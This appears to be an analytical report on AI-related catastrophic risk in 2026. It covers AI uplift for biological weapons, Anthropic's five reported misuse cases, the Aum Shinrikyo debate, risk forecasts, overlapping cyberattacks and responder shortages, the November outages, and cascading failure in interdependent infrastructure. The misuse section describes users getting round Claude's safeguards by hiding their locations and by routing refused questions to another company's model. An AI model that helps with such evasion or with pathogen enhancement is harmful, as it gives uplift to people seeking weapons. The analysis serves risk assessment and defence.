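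None of these studies used the models of late 2026, and developers' assurances have since become weaker. Anthropic writes in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, it says the evidence "is no longer certain" and it "cannot make that same assurance". It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on biological questions, a precaution based on uncertainty rather than a finding that the model is dangerous. In its risk reporting, Anthropic also assesses the production of novel weapons as a separate threat. A trial of novices provides almost no evidence about that threat, because the people most likely to attempt it are experts.

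Better evidence would require more and faster trials. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one about every six months and starting to design studies of experts now. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. Unlike a volunteer, who can go home when an experiment fails, a determined attacker may keep trying for years, but the attacker also has to hide.

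### Anthropic's five cases

The same September report describes five cases of possible misuse of Anthropic's products for biological weapons, all involving working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic believes this is the first such evidence any private company has published about its own products.

In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. The application described the work as civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the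 same research.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a pathogen with pandemic potential. The filters kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a reseller's customer used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The remaining two cases involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of natural toxins and a program for modifying them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in its progress reports vague.

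The application that Opus 5 drafted proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. It doesn't quite fit the summary in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), which describes the five cases as users who hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Anthropic worried that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to strengthen a virus. Biologists call this problem dual use, and it runs through all five cases.

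The cases also do not establish intent. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, spoke of "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm. Scientists in unsupported regions have to hide their country to use Claude for any purpose, so doing so does not by itself show harmful intent. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

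The cases also provide little evidence about capability. Nobody knows how far these researchers would have got without Claude, so the uplift can't be measured, and the report does not describe a finished weapon. Writing an application in an hour saves an expert some days of desk work, but the laboratory work remains. The users were also trained scientists with institutional support, unlike a typical terrorist cell. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls, and that filters alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones. It wants to reserve its strongest biological capabilities for verified users. The cases support that conclusion, though it also suits Anthropic's interests as a company deciding whom to sell to.

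### The dispute over Aum Shinrikyo

There is very little evidence about how terrorist groups would fare with biological weapons, and most of it comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers. The cult is best known for its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but in the years before that it also ran a biological weapons programme. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* calls it the most extensive non-state programme of its kind yet discovered. The programme failed repeatedly, even though the cult had money, premises, members with scientific degrees and leaders who wanted mass death.

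Sceptics argue that if a group with Aum's advantages could not carry out a large biological attack, a poorer one with a chatbot is unlikely to. Bergen (2026), writing in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after September 11, and suggests that officials who knew the history of such groups might have doubted that al-Qaeda could carry out such an attack. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain more broadly that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons.

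Marshall and Juelich, replying in *War on the Rocks* on November 20, 2026, dispute the premise that Aum had the expertise it needed, according to the Russian-language account of their article in Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* (2026). The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine, left a doctorate in a related field unfinished, and had no deep knowledge of the particular agents the cult was trying to use. A weapons programme also needs several kinds of engineering. The head delegated important tasks to people with no biological training. When suitable equipment would have taken too long to arrive, the cult's leader ordered members to build their own, and it kept breaking down.

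They also draw on interviews with former members, and on research by Richard Danzig and colleagues, to argue that Aum could not use even the knowledge it had. Secrecy kept members from consulting the people who could have answered their questions. Senior figures made technical decisions they did not understand, and rivalry encouraged members to deploy things before properly checking that they worked. Al-Qaeda had similar trouble. It hoped to build a programme quickly and cheaply by recruiting a specialist, but its microbiologist complained of too little time, money and staff, and was unwilling to do the laboratory work personally.

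Marshall and Juelich think AI could remove both kinds of obstacle. A model can supply expertise in many fields at once, so a group needn't recruit an expert in each, and it can also operate more specialised software. They cite an experiment in which Claude, given five plain-language prompts, used twelve design tools to propose molecules that would bind to a toxin. In laboratory tests, 17 of the molecules worked. This partly answers Kaelber, who distinguishes chatbots from dedicated biological design tools. They also argue that the Boko Haram factions Juelich studied already use AI in the way Aum could have used an honest adviser, for instance to find out why an operation failed.

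They are right that Aum's failure is poor evidence about the next group, because it is a single case and many of its causes were particular to the cult. But Aum's history also counts against their conclusion. Its leader overruled people who knew better, and could have ignored a chatbot just as easily. With the conventional weapons that Boko Haram uses, a mistake is obvious at once and the group can try again within days, whereas a faulty biological product may give no sign of what went wrong, or even that anything did.

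AI might matter most by helping attackers learn from failure. According to Bleek, repeated failure did not discourage Aum. In the chain above, five independent attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, would give about a 15 percent chance of at least one success. If each had an 8 percent chance, the total would be about 34 percent. Aum's attempts were far from independent, because the same weaknesses spoiled each one. A group that could correctly diagnose its mistakes would gain more from each new attempt than Aum did, but nobody has tested whether AI can help people do this when they are working in secret with poor equipment.

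### Putting a number on the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This includes epidemics that begin with a laboratory accident as well as those caused by terrorism.

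In the full study, the median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, or about one every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those annual risks amount to 3 percent and 14 percent. The experts thought that safeguards on the models and screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk almost back to the baseline.

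Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so in 2025, within months of the survey. Their 1.5 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the current risk, because they treated a test score as a sign of practical help, and the laboratory trial has since shown that the two are only loosely connected. Today they might give a lower figure for the same score, or a higher one because of the other capabilities models have gained since.

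GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers using a model with six parameters, which run from the number of people with the intent and resources to attack, through technical and operational success, to whether an epidemic follows and how many people die. In this model, if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a complex virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians. GovAI drew on a forecasting survey and interviews with experts, so its agreement with the survey is weaker confirmation than it looks.

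This condition is hard to meet. In the laboratory trial, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it, and by the usual statistical standard the data rule out an improvement of more than about 7 points. The trial's tasks and participants differed from those in GovAI's model, but the AI systems of mid-2025 do not seem to have provided the help that the model assumes. It is not yet known whether systems from late 2026 would, and the next trial should test this.

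### A rare event among frequent ones

Experience will correct these estimates very slowly. If the annual risk rose to 1.5 percent, there would still be an 86 percent chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and those years would look like proof that the worry was exaggerated. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen often enough for the NCSC to compare one month with the last, and a company that suffers a break-in can fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

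Severity also varies far more. GovAI's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths for each additional epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085), while the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. Most biological attacks would probably resemble the letters or fail altogether, and nearly all the expected damage comes from a few very large events. A typical attack is therefore almost no guide to the expected damage, and planning for the average would mean preparing for an outcome that hardly ever happens.

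The two kinds of attack therefore have different effects on how often they coincide. If a serious cyberattack hit a country's hospitals once a month, an outbreak that lasted four months would overlap with about four of them, without any attacker planning it. Almost all cyberattacks, however, would take place when there was no such outbreak. If there were half as many cyberattacks, an average outbreak would still overlap with two, while halving the chance of an outbreak would prevent half of all the coincidences.

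How much a simultaneous cyberattack worsens an outbreak depends on the outbreak's size. When only a handful of people are ill, even a hospital network working on paper can treat them, and the two attacks together do almost no more harm than they would separately. An epidemic that killed a million people in one country would be a systemic crisis on its own, and would overwhelm hospitals even if all their computers worked. The cyberattack makes the most difference when an outbreak needs nearly all of a health service's capacity, but the service could have coped without the cyberattack.

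## How attacks overlap and exhaust the response

Two attacks compete for the same responders only if the second arrives before the responders have finished with the first. How often that happens depends on how frequently attacks arrive and how long the damage from each takes to repair.

### Independent attacks

Suppose that serious attacks hit a country at an average rate r, that none of them makes another more or less likely, and that each takes a time T to repair. An attack is still open today only if it began within the last T. The number open now is therefore the number that arrived in a window of length T, which averages rT. Counts of independent events follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k open attacks as

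$$P(k) = e^{-rT}\,\frac{(rT)^k}{k!}$$

Subtracting the chances of none and of one leaves the chance of an overlap:

$$P(\text{2 or more}) = 1 - e^{-rT}(1 + rT)$$

With six attacks a year and a month to repair each, the average number open at once, rT, is 0.5, and two or more are open 9 percent of the time, or about 33 days a year. If AI tripled the rate to 18 a year, rT would be 1.5, and two or more would be open 44 percent of the time, or about 161 days a year. The share of time with three or more attacks open would rise even more sharply, from 1.4 percent to 19 percent.

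If defenders responded to the tripled rate by halving the repair time, the overlap would fall from 44 to 17 percent. The rate and the repair time enter the formula only as a product, so halving repair time reduces overlap exactly as much as preventing half of the attacks. This is useful to defenders, who have more control over how fast they recover than over how often someone attacks them. But repair time includes more than technical work. After the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the main benefits platform was offline for six days while staff checked that systems were safe.

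The result also holds when repair times vary, with T as their average. However, it counts every overlap between attacks, and only some overlaps compound. If the victims of two open attacks share no staff, suppliers or customers, the interaction effect is about zero.

### Common causes

Attacks are often not independent. Suppose that each of ten organisations has a 5 percent chance of being out of action in a given month. If their failures are independent, three or more are down together in about 1 percent of months, and all ten in about one month in ten trillion. If every failure comes from one flaw that all ten share, all ten are down in 5 percent of months. Both cases average half an organisation down per month, so the average alone does not show the difference.

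Flaws in one widely used tool can force many organizations to respond at once. According to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, European governments took websites offline on October 21 after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The governments had all built their sites with PHP, though they did not share a network or an attacker.

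A shared supplier has the same effect, since one mistake at a large software company can stop work at thousands of its customers. A widely available AI model is a less familiar common cause. When a developer releases an open-weight model that is better at breaking into networks, every attacker can get it the same day, and r rises for everybody at once. Such clustering matters even if the total number of attacks in a year stays the same. If the six attacks in the first example tended to fall within the same two months, three or more would be open about 10 percent of the time over the year, instead of 1.4 percent.

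### Attacks that inspire others

Attacks can also cause further attacks. Other people copy them, enemies of the attackers retaliate, or criminals use passwords stolen from one company to break into another. If each attack triggers n more on average, and each of those triggers n more in turn, the average size of a cluster, counting the attack that started it, is

$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

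The average cluster contains 1.25 attacks when n is 0.2, two when n is 0.5, and ten when n is 0.9. A small rise in n therefore adds many more attacks when n is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds less than a fifth of an attack to the average cluster, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from five to ten. When n reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and attacks keep multiplying until something changes, such as attackers running out of easy targets.

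AI could plausibly raise n by shortening the time it takes to copy an attack, because an AI agent can work from a published description of someone else's break-in. Nobody appears to have measured this.

Evidence that attacks cluster is older and mixed. *Self-Exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorist Activity* (Porter and White, 2012) examined daily counts of terrorist attacks in Indonesia from 1994 to 2007. Its model based the chance of an attack on the time since previous ones, and also had to allow for several coordinated attacks on the same day. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States incited at least 0.3 more, with the extra risk lasting 13 days on average. That implies clusters of about 1.4 killings. Most of those killings were not terrorism, and the finding is disputed. Lankford and Tomek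 (2018) studied mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013 and concluded that the apparent clusters could be random. Independent events do bunch together by chance, as the 9 percent in the first example shows.

*Contagion in Cyber Security Attacks* (Baldwin et al., 2017) analysed records of threats to ten internet services between 2003 and 2011 and found strong evidence that attacks on some services signalled more attacks on others. *Multivariate Hawkes Process for Cyber Insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2021) found that a model in which each breach raises the chance of another could capture the pattern of data breaches in the United States.

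Such a model can fit the data equally well whether one breach led to the next or the same flaw caused both. The difference may not matter to an insurer, since the claims arrive together either way. It matters for prevention, because repairing the flaw stops the clusters it causes but not those caused by imitation. All of these studies except Lankford and Tomek's support the general expectation that attacks cluster. But all five predate the AI agents that attackers now use, so none can provide a current value of n.

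### A queue for responders

The Poisson calculation assumes that every victim gets a repair team immediately. At the opposite extreme, a single team handles one attack at a time in order of arrival. Let u be the share of the team's capacity in use, which is rT. If a new victim finds L attacks already open on average, the team needs LT to clear those and another T for the new one, so the average time to resolution is W = T(L + 1). The average number open is also the arrival rate multiplied by how long each stays open, so L = rW. Substituting the second equation into the first gives W = T + uW, and therefore

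$$W = \frac{T}{1-u}$$

The average victim waits five times as long for a resolution when responders are at 90 percent of capacity as when they are at 50 percent, and ten times as long at 95 percent. Waits can grow this much even if the attacks themselves get no worse.

Having a limited number of responders also increases overlap, because attacks stay open while they wait for a team. With one team, two or more attacks are open at once for a fraction u² of the time. The table shows this fraction for the three cases above.

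| Attacks a year | Work on each | Two or more open, unlimited teams | Two or more open, one team | Average time to resolution, one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 month | 9% | 25% | 2 months |
| 18 | 1 month | 44% | Backlog grows by 6 a year | No limit |
| 18 | Half a month | 17% | 56% | 2 months |

In the second case the team can finish only 12 repairs a year while 18 attacks arrive, so its backlog keeps growing. Halving the repair time would let it finish up to 24 a year, enough to keep the backlog from growing indefinitely.

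The formula assumes that attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, that repair times follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few very long ones), that the team always works at the same speed, and that no victim gives up. Clustered attacks and staff exhaustion lengthen delays, while more teams shorten them considerably. If ten teams share one list of victims and are busy 90 percent of the time, the average time to resolution is about 1.7 times T instead of ten times, because one of the teams is likely to become free soon. The tenfold delay therefore applies to a small group of irreplaceable specialists. In a large market of responders, delays stay short until nearly all responders are busy, and then grow quickly.

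Under triage, responders take the most serious cases first, which breaks the assumption that cases are handled in order of arrival. If one team is busy 90 percent of the time, a fifth of its cases are severe, and it drops everything else when a severe one arrives, then severe cases take about 1.2 times T and the rest about 12 times T. The average over all cases is still 10 times T. Triage adds no capacity, but it shifts the delay to victims who can better withstand it, which may prevent most of the harm. It depends on recognising which cases are severe. An intrusion that looks minor may be the foothold for a serious attack, and under triage it would wait the longest.

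### The shortage of responders in autumn 2026

Responders began reporting a shortage in October, which some in the industry call "Black October". On October 29 alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Reuters surveyed 16 companies in incident response, technology and insurance, and most reported large increases in breaches that month, according to Claims Journal. Many of the increases were between 30 and 100 percent, compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026. Cisco's caseload was more than double its average for the year. Kroll's was up 72 percent on the previous October, and Booz Allen Hamilton's was up 27 percent.

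These increases are large enough to exhaust a firm that had seemed comfortably staffed. A firm whose caseload doubles will run out of capacity if it was already using more than half of it. With a 72 percent increase, the firm will run out if it was using more than 58 percent.

*Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he contacted for help were full. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, McMillan's November 18 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, also describes so much security work "that incident responders are turning away business". A firm that turns away work keeps its own queue short, so its records can look good while the victims it refused wait elsewhere or try to manage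 alone.

Sophos and Huntress saw no surge, with about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7's total rose 41 percent, but its severe incidents stayed level. Its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If severe incidents also stayed level at other firms, triage should have protected the worst-hit victims.

Sophos's incident count was flat, but its billable hours rose 23 percent, so apparently each incident took more work and T rose even though r did not. In the one-team model, that increase would take a team from 75 to 92 percent busy and raise the average time to resolution from 4 to about 16 times the original T. The effect would be smaller at Sophos, which has many teams, but the example shows why counting attacks is a poor way to measure the load on responders.

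False alarms also take up capacity, because a team has to investigate each one before it knows that nothing is wrong. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists false alarms, attacks and newly found flaws among the things overwhelming defenders.

Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. When this happens, a victim that depends on the attackers to unlock its files takes longer to recover, however many responders it has hired.

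Response firms profit when their services seem scarce, which is a reason for caution about their figures. They also used different baselines, and one month is too short to establish a trend. But turning customers away costs them money, and the reports come from several countries. There probably was a real shortage in October and November, though it is less clear that the shortage left severe attacks unattended. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks expect the workload to require structural changes in security teams, which suggests they do not think the workload will ease by itself.

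### The outages of November 2026

While responders were busy, several large computer systems failed in the United States. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine failures between November 12 and 17.

Microsoft 365 failed first, and more than 450 million users could not send or receive email. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, according to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). On Friday, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had what its *Nationwide Ground Stop* calls a technical problem. The FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. According to Hochstein, the working hypothesis is that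 installing a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, set off a flood of connection attempts that saturated the network.

On Monday, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some involving other banks. On Tuesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, began having trouble with the internal network its staff use for classified messages. The disruption lasted three days. It did not harm intelligence operations, according to sources cited in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

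The government concluded that there had been no coordinated attack, though many people had suspected one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on November 18 that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The FBI's deputy director said its agents had found no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Officials had earlier weakened their own case by giving different explanations for the FAA's failure, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had suggested that AI might have been responsible (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The finding is still credible because the reported causes are specific and differ from one another. They include a router in Arkansas and a bug at a bank,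 which have no obvious connection.

Ruling out an attack still took work. The FBI's cyber teams took part in the investigations from the beginning, when they could have been helping victims of real intrusions. Frequent attacks add to this work, because they give investigators better reason to suspect that any large failure is another attack.

### The burden of repair

AI may have contributed to some of the outages indirectly, through the wave of repairs that Britain's NCSC had told organisations to expect. If one repair in a thousand causes an outage, an organisation that increases its repairs from 100 a month to 500 will go from about one repair-related outage a year to one every two months. Rushed repairs are also more likely to cause outages because there is less time to test them. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies,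 businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The NSA outage is the best evidence for this. In October, the NSA recommended critical patches for PHP, noting the language's wide use. The following month, Clayton said that patching PHP had left some of the agency's own systems unable to restart as expected. Matishak (2026) cautioned at the time, in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that nobody had established whether AI or a person found the flaw. But Hochstein reports that the patch was for the PHP flaws discovered in October, and according to Reuters, researchers using AI found flaws in PHP that month. The link to AI is therefore likely, though no official has confirmed it.

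Evidence for the other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that Wall Street executives and NSA sources told Congress that updates meant to stop AI-enabled attacks had triggered the failures. A congressional official told the *Sun* that organisations were installing "more than the system was designed for". However, Hochstein found that the NSA's outage was the only one that any report explicitly tied to repairing vulnerabilities. A router replacement and a server upgrade are maintenance that many organisations would have done without AI.

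Repairs can also exhaust responders without causing any outage, because in many organisations the same people install updates and deal with intrusions. If attacks take 40 percent of a team's time and urgent repairs take 30 percent, the team has 30 percent left. Doubling the repairs uses up that remainder, and in the queue model the time to resolve an attack then grows without limit. An organisation that hurries its repairs may therefore have fewer people free to respond to attacks that succeed anyway.

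### Old systems and closer attention

In *Outages keep piling up*, the security journalist Zack Whittaker instead blames decades of neglected maintenance, along with layoffs and government cuts that removed the people who understood the old systems. Age and repairs can also cause outages together, because an old system is more likely to break when someone updates it. Clayton told Congress that mixtures of old and new equipment make upgrades harder. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding flaws in them.

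Whittaker also doubts whether outages have become more common. After one big failure, people notice smaller ones and journalists report them. Microsoft had a longer outage in September that received much less attention.

If newsworthy outages happened independently at an average of two a week, the Poisson formula implies that a calendar week with nine or more would occur in about one year in 80. At three a week, it would occur in nearly one year in five, and at four a week, in two years out of three. Closer attention that doubled the number of outages reaching the news from two a week to four would therefore make such a week occur in most years, even if no more systems were failing. Choosing between these explanations would require a count of outages over several years that did not depend on press coverage.

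## How failure spreads between dependent systems

The outages of November 2026 happened close together, but as far as investigators know, none of them caused another. In a cascade, each failure causes the next, so a single attack can disable services that the attacker never touched. The path it takes depends on what each service needs from the others. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted these needs into four kinds:

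- Physical: one system needs something that another produces, as a water pump needs electricity.
- Cyber: one system needs information from another, as a power company's control room needs measurements from its substations.
- Geographic: several systems share a location, so one fire or flood can damage all of them.
- Logical: any other link, usually through rules, markets or human decisions. A rumour of a fuel shortage, for example, can make drivers fill their tanks and empty the filling stations.

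Protection against one kind of dependency may do nothing about another. A generator replaces missing electricity, but it doesn't help a computer that has installed a faulty update. A second cable is a useful backup only if it doesn't run through the same tunnel as the first. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses focus on physical and cyber dependencies, although logical ones matter too.

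### A cascade in Berlin, hour by hour

Early on January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge that carried power cables over a canal in southwest Berlin. A far-left group called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility in a statement that the authorities confirmed was genuine, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). The attack is not known to have involved AI, but it shows in unusual detail how the loss of electricity spreads.

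The cables ran side by side, so one fire destroyed several at once. The district authority's review, Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf's *Bericht zur Nachbereitung der Krisenbewältigung durch das Bezirksamt* (2026), puts the first failure at 5:44 a.m. By 6:26, five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables were out of service. About 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost power in freezing weather, according to the grid operator's timeline, Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026).

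Telecommunications failed soon afterwards. The batteries at Berlin's mobile phone sites last only about 30 minutes, according to *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), the report of a commission the mayor appointed after the attack. DKKV, Germany's disaster reduction committee, counted 86 failed masts. Landlines and internet access also failed, and many people could not call the emergency services. Temporary masts at the edge of the area restored emergency calls after about 48 hours, but only where their signal reached.

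Supermarkets lost electronic payments and refrigeration, so they closed and either moved their chilled food or threw it away. The heating plant next to the bridge kept running, but the pumps that distribute its heat had no electricity, so about 12,000 homes lost district heating. Broemme and colleagues found that gas or hot water still reached almost every building, and that the heating systems lacked only an ignition spark or the 20 to 30 watts that a circulation pump needs. Solar panels were little help because about 95 percent of Berlin's installations cannot run without the grid.

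Generators provided temporary power, but they also made organisations dependent on fuel. One clinic's 1,800 litres of diesel lasted about 20 hours. Nobody had planned deliveries, so at first each organisation found its own fuel, and later the army helped. The hospitals managed on emergency power.

The water supply held up best. The local waterworks had its own emergency supply, and the water company kept mobile generators ready for sewage pumping stations. DKKV still reports interruptions in high-rise buildings, whose own pumps need electricity to lift water to the upper floors.

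Repair crews dug up cables and reconnected them by hand, restoring power to about 15,000 households by Sunday evening. They also built a temporary high-voltage line. Nearly everyone had power again by 2:10 p.m. on Wednesday, 104 hours after the first cable failed.

Broemme and colleagues report no injuries and say the property damage cannot be quantified. In *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung*, Brinker (2026) asked the city government for the total cost, but the government could give figures for only a few items, including about €200,000 of damage to technical equipment at the Free University and more than €100,000 at a research centre.

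The harm was limited partly because the blackout area stretched at most three kilometres from north to south, so anyone reasonably mobile could reach an open shop or pharmacy outside it. The commission warns against extrapolating to larger blackouts from this event, which affected under 3 percent of Berliners. In a citywide blackout, most people would have no district with power within walking distance, and crews could not borrow as much equipment from other districts.

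A simple formula describes the effect of batteries and stocks. If the supply fails for T hours and the backup lasts B hours, the service that depends on it is down for

$$F = \max(0,\; T - B)$$

hours. A phone mast with half an hour of battery is down for almost the whole of a 104-hour power cut, while a waterworks with five days of fuel stays in service throughout. Backup therefore makes short outages harmless, but its benefit runs out at a definite time, and services with similar stocks will fail at about the same hour.

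### Two networks that need each other

In Berlin, failure spread outward from the electricity supply. The damage could be much worse if the power system also depended on the services it supplied. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this case with two networks of equal size, A and B. The nodes of A could be power stations, and those of B the computers that control them. Each node is paired with one node in the other network, and the two depend on each other. Random links join the nodes within each network, with an average of k per node.

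1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Some of the surviving nodes in A have now lost their connection to the network's main cluster. They stop working, and so do their partners.
3. These losses cut off more nodes in B, which stop working along with their partners in A.
4. The process goes back and forth until no more nodes lose their connection.

Suppose k is 4 and 40 percent of the nodes fail at the start. The share still working falls from 60 percent to 53, 43, 39 and then 36 percent over the next four rounds, and keeps falling until nothing works. If only 38 percent fail at the start, the process stops with 37 percent still working.

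The reason for this sudden change lies in how nodes stay connected. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and S the share still working at the end. In a single random network, a node keeps working if it survives and has at least one link to the main cluster. The chance that it has no such link is e to the power −kS, so

$$S = p\,(1 - e^{-kS})$$

When S is small, the right-hand side is close to pkS, so a working cluster can exist only if pk is greater than 1. A single network therefore breaks up when the surviving share falls to 1/k. In the dependent pair, a node needs a link to the main cluster in both networks, which squares the bracket:

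$$S = p\,(1 - e^{-kS})^2$$

When S is small, the right-hand side is close to pk²S², which is far less than S. A small working cluster therefore can't survive, so the pair can't shrink gradually to nothing. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the pair fails when p falls to 2.4554/k, while 1.2564/k of the nodes still work. For k = 4, p = 0.614 and S = 0.314, which satisfy the equation because 0.614 × (1 − e^−1.256)² = 0.314. With four links per node, a single network breaks up after losing 75 percent of its nodes, and a dependent pair breaks up after losing about 39 percent.

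| Nodes lost at the start (k = 4) | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The two dependent networks do not look much worse than the single network until shortly before they collapse, so someone watching only the losses so far would get little warning.

Hubs, which are nodes with many links, usually help a single network withstand random failures. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and losing that node disables the hub. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, dependent networks were easier to break when their nodes varied more in how many links they had.

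Real systems rarely depend on each other completely. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks, A and B, in which some nodes can work without a partner in the other network. If every node in B needs A, but fewer than about 21 percent of the nodes in A need B, the working part of B shrinks gradually as more of A fails. Electricity and mobile phones are probably closer to this case, because nearly all masts need grid power but few power stations need the mobile network.

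The shape of the networks also matters. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examined lattices, in which nodes link only to nearby nodes. Two coupled lattices collapsed abruptly no matter how weak the coupling was.

### How the model compares with real grids

The model leaves out much of what determines whether a real blackout spreads. When a power line fails, its electricity shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail hundreds of miles away, but the model doesn't include these flows. It also leaves out batteries, repair crews and operators who can cut off one district to save the rest, so it exaggerates some dangers. But it may understate the danger of an attack, because it removes nodes at random, while an attacker can choose the ones that matter most.

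Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared it with simulations that include electrical flows. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.4 links per node. By the formula above, a fully dependent pair of random networks with that few links per node would collapse before losing any nodes (2.4554 divided by 2.42 is more than 1). The Polish grid isn't random, but the calculation is a good reason not to apply the thresholds literally.

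Korkali and colleagues connected the simulated grid to a communication network that carried measurements and commands, then made 5 percent of the nodes fail at random. They tested three versions. In the first, the communication equipment had perfect backup power, and in the second, it sometimes failed when the local electricity did. More coupling made the grid more robust in both, because controllers could reduce the load on lines before the lines failed. Coupling did harm only in the third version, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment connected to it. The researchers consider that version unrealistic because engineers try to design systems to prevent this.

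This is strong evidence that coupling is not always harmful. It is weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because the simulated communication network could fail but could not send false commands. An intruder who controlled the network might use the same connections to cause overloads.

Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, mapped 20,085 European substations and 552 buildings that house internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. They estimated which substations supplied each building, then simulated a targeted loss of the 5 percent of substations most central to the grid. The loss directly cut power to only 0.1 percent of exchange sites, but the figure rose to between 9 and 52 percent once the damaged grid split into separate islands. The range is wide because whether each island keeps power depends on whether it has enough generation to meet its demand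 at that moment.

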